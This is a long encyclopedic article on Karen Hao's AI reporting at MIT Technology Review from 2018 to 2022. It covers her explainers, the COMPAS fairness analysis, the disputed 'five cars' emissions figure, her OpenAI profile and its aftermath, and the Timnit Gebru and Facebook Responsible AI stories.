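# Karen Hao's AI reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2018–2022

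## The Algorithm newsletter and Hao's early reporting, 2018–2019

Karen Hao is an American journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for *MIT Technology Review* from 2018 to early 2022. The magazine belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Hao had earlier earned a degree in mechanical engineering. She began with a weekly newsletter and a run of explainers. She then profiled the AI company OpenAI in February 2020, investigated the ethics teams at Google and Facebook, and published a series in April 2022 that compared the AI industry to a colonial power.

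Hao worked in Silicon Valley before becoming a journalist. According to MIT Technology Review's staff biography, she was an application engineer at the first startup to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and then a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz. The startup disappointed her. In WiDS Worldwide's *Covering AI and Ethics Washing in the Tech Industry*, she recalled colleagues who sincerely wanted to use technology for social change but had no incentive or way to do so.

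*The Algorithm*, the magazine's AI newsletter, was running by November 2018 and was free at first. By December 2020 MIT Technology Review was sending it out on Fridays under the tagline "Artificial intelligence, demystified", and a "Subscriber Exclusive" label on the sign-up page suggests that it was behind a paywall by then. The magazine also published some issues as articles on its website. The readers evidently included both researchers and non-specialists. In one early issue, *What is machine learning?* (2018), Hao likened a neural network to a brain, then told any cringing researchers to stop "pooh-poohing the analogy". The Webby Awards, annual prizes for work on the internet, list the newsletter as a 2019 nominee and credit Hao as its reporter.

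### Explaining the field

On 10 November 2018 Hao published a flowchart, drawn on the back of an envelope, for working out whether a product uses AI. Hao wrote that most of what people call AI is machine learning, which MIT Technology Review (2018) described alongside the drawing as "just a tiny fraction of what AI could be". *In Machines We Trust*, a podcast that Jennifer Strong hosted and Hao co-produced, later turned the flowchart into an audio game.

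A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict or decide, instead of following rules written by hand. Hao summarized this as "find the pattern, apply the pattern". Netflix does this with viewing habits, and voice assistants do it with sound. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units. Developers train such a network by repeatedly adjusting it until its outputs fit the data.

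Hao's explainer used dogs to illustrate three kinds of machine learning. Supervised learning, where people label the data in advance, is like a sniffer dog that knows which scent it is after. Unsupervised learning is like a dog sorting unfamiliar objects by smell, and reinforcement learning is like teaching a dog a trick with treats. Hao wrote that unsupervised techniques were less popular because their applications were less obvious. That part is now dated, because a closely related approach produced large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Nobody has to label the text, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was an early example. OpenAI says its mission is to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically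 valuable work.

In *This is how AI bias really happens*, Hao explained AI bias, the systematically worse treatment of some groups of people by a machine-learning model. She argued that it can start when a company decides what the model is for, although people usually blame biased data. A credit card company that wants to predict "creditworthiness" must first choose a goal, such as maximising profit or maximising the number of loans that customers repay. If it chooses profit, and subprime loans turn out to be profitable, using the model will lead the company into predatory lending that no one there intended. The data can add further bias. They may contain too few dark-skinned faces, or they may reflect old prejudice, as happened when Amazon's recruiting tool learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Developers also choose which attributes the model considers, and the effect of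 that choice on bias is harder to measure than its effect on accuracy.

Probably the best of these early pieces is *Can you make AI fairer than a judge?*, an interactive article that Hao and Jonathan Stray published in October 2019. It examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again before trial. Hao and Stray used data from Broward County, Florida, taken from a 2016 ProPublica investigation, and consulted Mutale Nkonde of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, among others. Readers choose the score above which a judge should keep a defendant in jail. At the default threshold, COMPAS would needlessly jail 16% of the black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 7% of the white ones. Readers can bring both figures to about 9% by setting a separate threshold for each race, but a white defendant with a score of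 7 would then be jailed while a black defendant with the same score would be released.

No setting fixes both problems, and the reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that police rearrest. Suppose the "high risk" label is right equally often in both groups, with probability *v*, and catches the same share *t* of the people who do go on to a new arrest. Then the share of the remaining defendants whom the court jails for nothing is

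*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

In the Broward data, *p* was 52% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, which makes the middle term 1.08 for black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. Unless prediction is perfect, the rate of needless jailing has to be about 1.7 times higher among black defendants, however good the programmers are. Hao and Stray pointed out that the gap in arrests partly reflects whom police choose to target, and that human judges face the same trade-off. They objected that the maker of COMPAS kept its workings secret, so defendants could not contest the choice someone had made for them.

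### The end of deep learning

For Hao's 2019 article *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, the magazine downloaded the abstract of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, a free online repository of scientific papers, up to 18 November 2018. It then tracked which words became more or less common over 25 years.

Three shifts showed up. Around 2000, words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" gave way to "data", "network" and "performance", as researchers gave up on writing human knowledge into programs by hand. After 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points, neural networks pushed out rival kinds of machine learning. And reinforcement learning climbed after AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. (Hao dated the defeat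 of "the world champion" to October 2015. AlphaGo's opponent that month was the European champion, Fan Hui; the famous match against Lee Sedol came in March 2016.)

Hao cautioned that the arXiv section begins only in 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's output. arXiv also has separate sections for machine learning, computer vision and language, where much neural-network research goes, so the count probably understates deep learning.

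This history is fairly sound, but the forecast did not come from the counts, which showed that neural networks had just taken over. It came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who observed that a different technique had reigned in every decade since the 1950s and that the 2020s should be no different. Hao concluded that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end". The line under the headline was initially bolder. In a same-day copy of MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), it described the era as "coming to an end", without the "may". The magazine had softened the line by January 2022, but by then other outlets had repeated the idea. Robitzki, at the news site Futurism, wrote as though the research community's attention were already shifting from deep learning.

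Deep learning was not being replaced. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a neural network with the same general design as GPT-2 and about a hundred times the size, and the large language models of 2026 are still deep neural networks. The decade's big change took place within deep learning, which a pattern of one technique replacing another could not account for. Hao's point about reinforcement learning held up better, since developers now routinely use it to refine language models. In 2026 the magazine's editors considered what might follow large language models and, according to TechTarget's report from their conference, said it might be more large language models.

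### Five cars

A number from June 2019 travelled further than any forecast. Training common large AI models, Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review (2019), "can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent", nearly five times what an average American car emits over its lifetime, manufacture included. (Carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO₂e, counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect.)

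The figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The three researchers ran four language-processing models for up to a day each and measured the power draw. They multiplied the power by the training hours that each model's developers had published, then by 1.58 for cooling and other data-centre overhead, and then by the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that one full training run emitted 192 pounds of CO₂e for the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model, and 1,438 pounds for BERT, a Google language model.

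The Amherst estimate of 626,155 pounds of emissions is for a neural architecture search that Google researchers ran to find an improved Transformer. In this kind of search, a program tries out thousands of network designs and keeps the best. This one went through some 15,000 candidate models and, by the Amherst estimate, emitted over 3,200 times as much as training the larger Transformer once. Describing the figure as the emissions from "training a model" therefore attributes the whole search to a single training run.

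Hao did explain this further down. She names architecture search as the source of the number, gives BERT's footprint as roughly 1,400 pounds, and reports arguably the most useful figure in the research: more than 78,000 pounds for a complete six-month project at Amherst, which Strubell and colleagues reconstructed from their own logs. The opening paragraph is misleading, but other sources were misleading in the same way. Strubell and colleagues had put the search in a table under the heading "Training one model", and New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) attached the same number to "a single AI".

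Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected the estimate in April 2021 in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every candidate was a full-size model, but the Google team had tested candidates on a small stand-in task. It used a smaller network, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and an eighth of the data in each step, which reduced computation another 8 times. That mistake alone inflated the estimate 18.7 times, and fixing it lowers the figure from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Google had also used more efficient chips and a data centre more efficient than the American average, which brings the figure to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original.

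A factor of 18.7 is a fairer measure of the error than the commonly quoted 88, because Strubell and colleagues had openly asked what the search would emit on ordinary hardware in an average data centre. The remaining factor of about five reflects Google's use of its own hardware and data centre. Patterson and colleagues also conceded that the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered across the original Google paper. But they had a good reply to Hao's line about high cost for "little performance benefit". Google reused the resulting design in a chatbot, Meena, which cut emissions from training it by about 48 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

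Here are the estimates in car lifetimes, at the 126,000 pounds per car that Strubell and colleagues used.

| What the estimate covers | CO₂e, pounds | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Transformer, one training run | 192 | 0.002 |
| BERT, one training run | 1,438 | 0.01 |
| Six-month research project | 78,468 | 0.6 |
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 626,155 | 5.0 |
| Architecture search, 2021 correction | 7,096 | 0.06 |
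| GPT-3, one training run in 2020 | about 1,217,000 | 9.7 |

Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (last row), using energy data from OpenAI and the average American electricity mix. The five-car claim was badly wrong about the models of 2019, but within about a year one real training run had exceeded it, which makes Hao's reporting harder to judge.

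Publications kept citing the old number after it was corrected. Fortune (2023) repeated the five-car comparison in December 2023, and a later environmental brief from Bowdoin College still gives 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one large model.

Meanwhile the argument has moved from training models to running them. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. They counted idle machines and cooling, which most earlier studies left out; a narrower count would have given 0.10. They did not count training, and a median is a poor guide to the longest and heaviest requests. At 0.24 watt-hours each, about 5.4 billion prompts would use as much energy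 as training GPT-3 did, so the total now depends heavily on how many prompts people send. Both the correction and this measurement come largely from Google staff (David Patterson and Jeff Dean worked on both). That is no reason to disbelieve them, but it does mean that outsiders were guessing in 2019 because companies had not published the data, and that they still have to rely on Google's own figures for Gemini.

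### Ethics-washing

On 27 December 2019, Hao published *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something*, an opinion piece about the gap between what AI companies announce and what they do. Ethics-washing means publicising ethical principles or teams without changing what a company does. Hao wrote that dozens of organisations had issued AI ethics guidelines that year, and that companies had rushed to set up what they called responsible AI teams, which work on the social effects of their AI, and to "parade them in front of the media".

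The evidence in the piece is thin. Hao's only worked example is a Google ethics board that had no power to veto projects and that Google dissolved after an outcry over some of its members. Although much of the piece is bleak, Hao credited San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville for banning public use of face recognition, and employees at Microsoft, Google and Salesforce for protesting against their own companies' contracts.

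But a reporter can test one factual claim Hao made in it, that few companies could show tangible changes in how they evaluated and approved their products. Reading guidelines is not enough to test this. A reporter has to find people inside a company who will say what the ethics team asked for and whether anyone with power over the product listened.

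## The 2020 profile of OpenAI

In August 2019 OpenAI let Hao spend three days at its San Francisco office. MIT Technology Review published her profile of the company, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, on 17 February 2020. She argued that OpenAI, a laboratory founded on openness, had become secretive and competitive, largely because it needed money.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research, code and patents. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs after training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced that the company would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller one instead. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient,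 defended the decision, arguing that labs have to think about misuse at some point. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to leave time to study the risks of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described this approach. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

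In March OpenAI became a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left a nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman became chief executive after stepping down that year as president of the startup investor Y Combinator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019).

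Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced without qualification that the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI". Hao arrived at OpenAI sixteen days after the announcement.

### Three days in the office

Hao later described the visit in *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*, an extract from her book *Empire of AI* that MIT Technology Review ran in 2025. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, met her on 7 August and told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. But OpenAI restricted where she could go and warned employees not to talk to her outside the interviews it had approved.

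Hao seems to have made up her mind about OpenAI early. "Right off the bat, I started realising that something was not right," she said in a May 2026 interview that Prophecy Update (2026) reposted. According to the interviewer, she was already somewhat cynical about startups with noble slogans, but OpenAI was supposed to be different.

Hao also drew on nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts, and on some internal documents she obtained. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. Anonymous sourcing is normal in reporting on a company that polices its staff's contact with the press, but readers cannot tell how many people supported a given claim or how senior they were.

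### The claims and the evidence for them

Hao's central claim was that there was "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates". The support for this claim is much stronger in some parts of the profile than in others.

OpenAI published a charter in 2018 setting out its principles, and Hao wrote that it was "so sacred" that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to it. Her evidence was a spreadsheet she had seen, in which OpenAI listed its expectations for each level of technical staff. Junior employees had to understand and internalise the charter, while senior ones also had to uphold it and hold colleagues to it. The spreadsheet also had columns for engineering and research skill, so adherence was one of several criteria. The religious language is Hao's own, and she also described Brockman reciting the charter "like scripture".

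Hao also had an internal strategy paper on publicity, which advised staff to treat machine-learning researchers as an audience for communications work and to antagonise them only on purpose. The paper shows that OpenAI managed its image with some care, but it doesn't confirm the suspicion of several outside researchers that withholding GPT-2 was a stunt. OpenAI said it had wanted to set a precedent for caution before models became more dangerous.

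Most of the evidence about secrecy came from sources Hao could not name. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile for AI practitioners, highlighted the non-disclosure agreements, the ban on talking to the press and the projects OpenAI kept quiet. Sources told Hao about one of these projects, a system that would learn from images, text and other data using enormous computing power. OpenAI's leaders reportedly thought it was the most promising route to AGI. This has held up, since OpenAI's later flagship models work with both text and images.

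Hao identified competition and fundraising as the causes. Brockman told her on the record that the leadership had concluded in 2017 that a nonprofit could not pay for the computing it needed to keep up. Hao used the word "erode" to describe what the need for money had done to the company's ideals. This was an interpretation, but she could have supported much of it with OpenAI's own announcements. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focused exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By July it was instead planning to license technology it developed before AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

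Hao also found little diversity among the staff. She looked up more than a hundred of them on LinkedIn and elsewhere, and nearly all were white or Asian. Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* highlighted a related exchange in which Brockman doubted that trying to "bake in" every ethical consideration from the very beginning could succeed. The article took this to mean that he saw ethics as an extra to add later. That is a bit unfair, because Brockman was asking when and how to bring in other perspectives.

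The profile opened with a staff poll. Employees voted each year on when AGI would arrive, and half of them thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2034. Hao noted that they mostly treated the vote as fun and that their estimates varied widely. It is also unclear whether they were forecasting the same thing. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke that any two employees would give different answers about what AGI was. She also said that the term had no definition, which is an overstatement. OpenAI's charter defines it by the "most economically valuable work" standard, although that standard leaves much open to dispute.

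### OpenAI's case

OpenAI had publicly explained its reasons for much of this well before Hao visited. In its charter, it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If AGI is coming anyway, the laboratories that build it will make most of the decisions about how safe it is and who benefits. A group that cannot afford the computing power will end up writing recommendations that those laboratories can ignore. On this view, raising capital serves the mission, and capping returns while keeping a nonprofit in charge was a serious attempt to take investors' money without giving them the final say.

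In the charter, OpenAI also warned that it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security. The increasingly closed laboratory Hao found in 2019 was therefore doing what it had announced a year earlier. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a lab that discovers how to make a dangerous system should probably not publish the instructions. Legenvre and Autio make the related point that OpenAI aimed to stop a few big companies from controlling AI and was never meant to be purely open source. Even the pay ladder looks more reasonable in this light, since a company that promises to put its mission ahead of profit has reason to promote people who take that promise seriously.

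This argument has two weak points. First, secrecy that protects the public also protects a company from its competitors, and an outsider usually can't tell which purpose it serves. Second, a laboratory that has to stay at the front speeds up the race it is worried about. OpenAI had anticipated the second problem, and promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The argument's strength therefore depends a good deal on whether OpenAI would have kept that promise.

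### Reactions

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded with three tweets. He said in one that OpenAI should be more open, and in another that every organisation developing advanced AI, including Tesla, should be regulated. The third was about Dario Amodei, the research director. CentrumXP's *Elon Musk nie ufa OpenAI w kwestii bezpieczenstwa sztucznej inteligencji* quoted it as "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high". The profile gave no grounds for this criticism, and the writer at Inverse thought Hao had been fairly positive about Amodei's intentions.

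Altman responded in an email to staff, which Hao obtained and quoted in the 2025 extract. He called the article "clearly bad" though not catastrophic, and conceded that it was "a fair criticism" to point to a gap between how people saw OpenAI and what it was. He proposed to address this with better messaging, and suggested that OpenAI present its planned API, a paid service for using its models over the internet, as a form of openness. He wrote that the most serious issue was the leak of internal documents, which was under investigation. OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for the next three years. It later invited her to interview employees for her book and then withdrew the invitation, according to The Nation (2025).

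Some researchers thought the tone was much harsher than the findings. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main scientific society for AI and a past critic of OpenAI, felt the profile read like a hit piece without the hit. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risks of AI seriously, agreed. One concluded that nobody should trust Hao in future.

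Others in the same discussion disagreed. One replied that a company calling itself OpenAI had little reason to complain when people expected openness, and that its announcements, including the Microsoft one, were hyped. Another pointed out that DeepMind and IBM had also been accused of hype. Another was less bothered by the secrecy than by Hao's description of employees who treated AI research "not as a job but as an identity", which they thought sounded likely to lead to burnout.

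Kambhampati had a point, because the profile describes no wrongdoing. A reader on the forum Tildes, in the thread *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, also found little in it that was new. But Hao had alleged a gap between OpenAI's image and its practice rather than wrongdoing, and Altman privately agreed that the gap existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted that she stopped short of dismissing the humanitarian mission.

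### The board crisis and the restructuring

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Hao, by then writing for *The Atlantic*, reported on the crisis with Charlie Warzel, drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees. She discussed the report in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. The programmer Willison (2023) thought the report strongly supported one theory of the dismissal, that it came from a deep disagreement over whether to release products quickly or develop AGI cautiously.

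Later evidence points more towards distrust of Altman personally. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation based on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei, according to Tech Brew. The episode most relevant to Hao's profile happened in 2019, around the time of the Microsoft deal, when Amodei found a provision in the contract that would have let Microsoft block mergers. This undercut the charter's promise to join forces with a safer rival. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even as Amodei read it aloud. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, and has reasons to remember it this way. Still, the episode is a better example of the misalignment Hao described than anything in the profile, and it happened within weeks of her visit.

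The inquiry into Altman's dismissal is also a good test of the claim about secrecy. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale but published only a short summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who worked on the *New Yorker* investigation, said that the findings were deliberately kept out of writing. Altman said that the new directors had received oral briefings, but Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an unnamed person with direct knowledge who called this "an absolute, outright lie". Without a written report, outsiders cannot check these accounts. OpenAI had also become more guarded about routine documents. When *Wired* asked for its governing documents, a spokesperson said that since 2022 it had followed industry practice in "not publicly distributing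 additional internal documents", according to DailyAI.

The crisis's implications for governance are more awkward for both sides. The safeguard that OpenAI had advertised in 2019 did exist, because a nonprofit board with no duty to investors was able to fire the chief executive. But the board couldn't sustain the decision against a workforce with valuable equity and a partner, Microsoft, that was ready to hire everyone. Hao had written in 2020 that OpenAI was obsessed with retaining its employees' loyalty, and in 2023 that loyalty mattered more than the legal structure.

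OpenAI then planned to change its structure and end the nonprofit's control. The open letter *Not For Private Gain* opposed this because it would sacrifice the safeguards of 2019. In May 2025 OpenAI gave in and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, although 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* suggested that the dispute was probably not over. The restructuring that October abolished the profit cap and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors.

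The nonprofit gave up almost three-quarters of the ownership, though Fortune (2026) described this as giving up that share of its control. Whether it got a good deal depends on how much the company ends up being worth. If OpenAI creates value *V* and would have owed its investors and employees at most *C* under the old caps, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*. It now gets about 0.26*V*, leaving aside a right to more shares if the price soars. The old terms were better for it if *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*. In 2019 OpenAI expected to generate "orders of magnitude" more than it would owe. If it was right, the nonprofit has given up most of what the cap was supposed to secure for humanity. OpenAI stresses instead that the Foundation is already among the best-funded philanthropic organisations in the world.

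Fortune also reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the new wording, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", is almost exactly how the 2018 charter states the mission, and the charter commits to safety in the next sentence.

### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose, and the case went to a three-week trial in spring 2026. He lost because he had filed too late, so the outcome did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Hao said in the interview reposted by Prophecy Update that she still felt vindicated by the evidence. She had some reason to, but the documents support one half of her argument much better than the other.

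Money was on the founders' minds early. According to Musk's lawyers, Brockman wrote in a private diary in November 2017 that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. Another line was "Financially what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* by publishing more of the notes from that day, in which Altman hoped that Musk would stay and wanted to avoid a war. It has also argued, in a post built around the founders' emails, that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the leaders were discussing a for-profit structure more than a year before they announced one, which fits what Brockman had told Hao.

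The emails give less support to the idea that OpenAI started out with ideals of openness and lost them. In 2015, Altman first proposed to Musk that a nonprofit develop technology that "belongs to the world" and that the people building it get "startup-like compensation", which is close to the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019. In January 2016, a few weeks after the public launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. The founders do seem to have sincerely hoped to collaborate with others. In an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group". But almost from the beginning, the founders privately regarded openness as temporary, while the public and many new recruits thought it was OpenAI's purpose. The gap Hao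 described did exist, but it began earlier than she thought.

In early 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models, as VICE reported in *Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side of History'*. That August, the company released its first openly downloadable language models since GPT-2, though its best models remain closed.

### The bet on scale

Hao was sceptical about AGI in 2020, as were most people in the field. She wrote that researchers still debated whether human-like autonomous systems were possible, and described two theories of how to build them. One held that the necessary techniques already existed and researchers only had to scale and assemble them, and the other that deep learning would not be enough and AGI would need a new paradigm. Most researchers' views fell between the two, but OpenAI had followed the "scale-and-assemble" theory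 almost exclusively. Hao observed that most of its breakthroughs came from applying far more computing power to ideas from other laboratories.

This now looks like a description of the strategy that worked, though some readers took it as a put-down. One on Tildes had suspected that GPT-2 was just a luxurious version of existing techniques, and felt confirmed. OpenAI now has about a billion users, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* marked the launch of a model that descends from GPT-2 through several rounds of scaling, with a great deal of reinforcement learning added. AI systems in late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do not yet outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical, so by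 the charter's definition AGI has not arrived. But the employees who expected it to take 15 years still have eight left, and their guess no longer looks eccentric.

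## Ethics teams at Google and Facebook, 2020–2021

Google and Facebook both employed people to find problems in the companies' own AI. Between December 2020 and March 2021, Hao reported on what happened to that work.

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. She had co-written a well-known paper showing that face recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The dispute was over another paper, then unpublished, about large language models. Hao obtained a draft from one of its six authors, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and summarised it on 4 December in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

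### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The draft was titled *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot stands for a language model that strings probable words together without understanding them.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that training large models takes so much electricity that they mostly benefit wealthy organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. It also warns that developers collect whatever text they can find on the internet, including racist and sexist language, and end up with more than anyone can check. According to the paper, a model trained this way will lag behind movements such as Black Lives Matter that are trying to change how people speak, and it will mostly reproduce the language of countries with a lot of text online.

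Gebru and her co-authors also thought the field was misdirecting its effort. Companies could make money from models that manipulate language well, so less work went into models that might understand it, or that could learn from smaller and more carefully chosen data. The models' fluent output can also easily fool people. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he was arrested.

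The argument about unchecked data has held up well, but the argument that work on large language models was misdirected effort has held up much less well, since those models became the most capable AI systems ever built.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Hao compared his criticism with the draft, which had 128 references and mentioned several such efforts but argued that they were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

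Dean's case on energy was stronger than Hao's article suggested. The draft relied on the "five cars" estimate. Hao told readers to treat such numbers as minimums, but Google's correction four months later showed that this one was far too high. Dean helped write that correction, so if the number was the problem, Google could have given the authors a better one.

### Fired or resigned

MIT Technology Review published Hao's interview with Gebru on 16 December 2020. Gebru said that at a meeting the day before she went on holiday, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, had told her to retract the paper. "I started crying," she recalled. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opened with the same scene. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response and asked for further discussion. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had retracted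 the paper or removed the authors' names.

Platformer published emails from both sides in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. When she asked who objected and why, Google offered to have her manager read her a confidential document whose authors she was not allowed to know.

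According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review, and said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". Google refused and said it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had asked to discuss an end date after her holiday, and that Google fired her by cutting off her account before she got back. She learned of it from her own staff. Google also reportedly objected to an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody acted on them.

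"Fired" is probably more accurate than "resigned". Gebru had threatened to resign on a date to be agreed, and Google ended her employment immediately. It is less clear that Google fired her to protect its language-model business. Gebru told Hao that she didn't think the outcome was just about the paper, and that she was still trying to work out what had happened. Google declined to comment on the interview.

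Gebru also said that Google had watered down her team's results before. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, used the phrase "fig leaf" for ethics work that changes nothing, a practice also known as ethics-washing. Gebru still thought companies should employ ethics researchers, but with legal protection for whistleblowers and more outside oversight. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out at a conference in March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

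### How Facebook tested its models

Facebook invited Hao in, as OpenAI had. In spring 2020, its AI communications director, Ari Entin, asked whether she wanted to look more deeply at the company's AI work. She chose to focus on Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through the company and now led its Responsible AI team. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (11 March 2021), Hao argued that his team had never made misinformation its main focus and would have failed if it had tried, because solving the problem would have slowed Facebook's growth.

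Hao reported that when a Facebook team trains a new model, perhaps to reorder people's news feeds or catch posts that break the rules, it tests the model on a small share of users and measures engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. If engagement falls too far, the team discards the model. Otherwise Facebook puts it into use and keeps monitoring it. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, said on the record that his engineers got an alert every few days when likes or comments were down, and then had to find the cause and decide whether to retrain any models.

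A ranking model can produce outrage even if nobody wants it to. The model predicts which posts a person will react to and moves them up the feed. People react strongly to inflammatory posts, so more people see them and react in turn. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in November 2018, with a chart showing engagement rising as posts came closer to breaking Facebook's rules. Testing models by their effect on engagement also discourages fixes, since a model that hides popular falsehoods will tend to reduce engagement.

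Zuckerberg's solution was to train more models to find borderline posts and rank them lower. Hao objected that a detector needed thousands of examples of each new kind of falsehood, and that the ranking system would still promote whatever the detector missed. Her first objection is weaker now that large language models can apply a written rule with few or no examples, but the second still holds.

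### The September 2018 meeting

Quiñonero set up his team in April 2018 with a broad brief to study how Facebook's algorithms affected society. The five founding members discussed ideas such as hiding extreme comments by default. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't help growth.

On 29 August Donald Trump and other Republicans used the hashtag #StopTheBias to step up their accusations that technology companies were suppressing conservatives. On 20 September Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and asked how to remove bias from the models that moderated posts. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and people.

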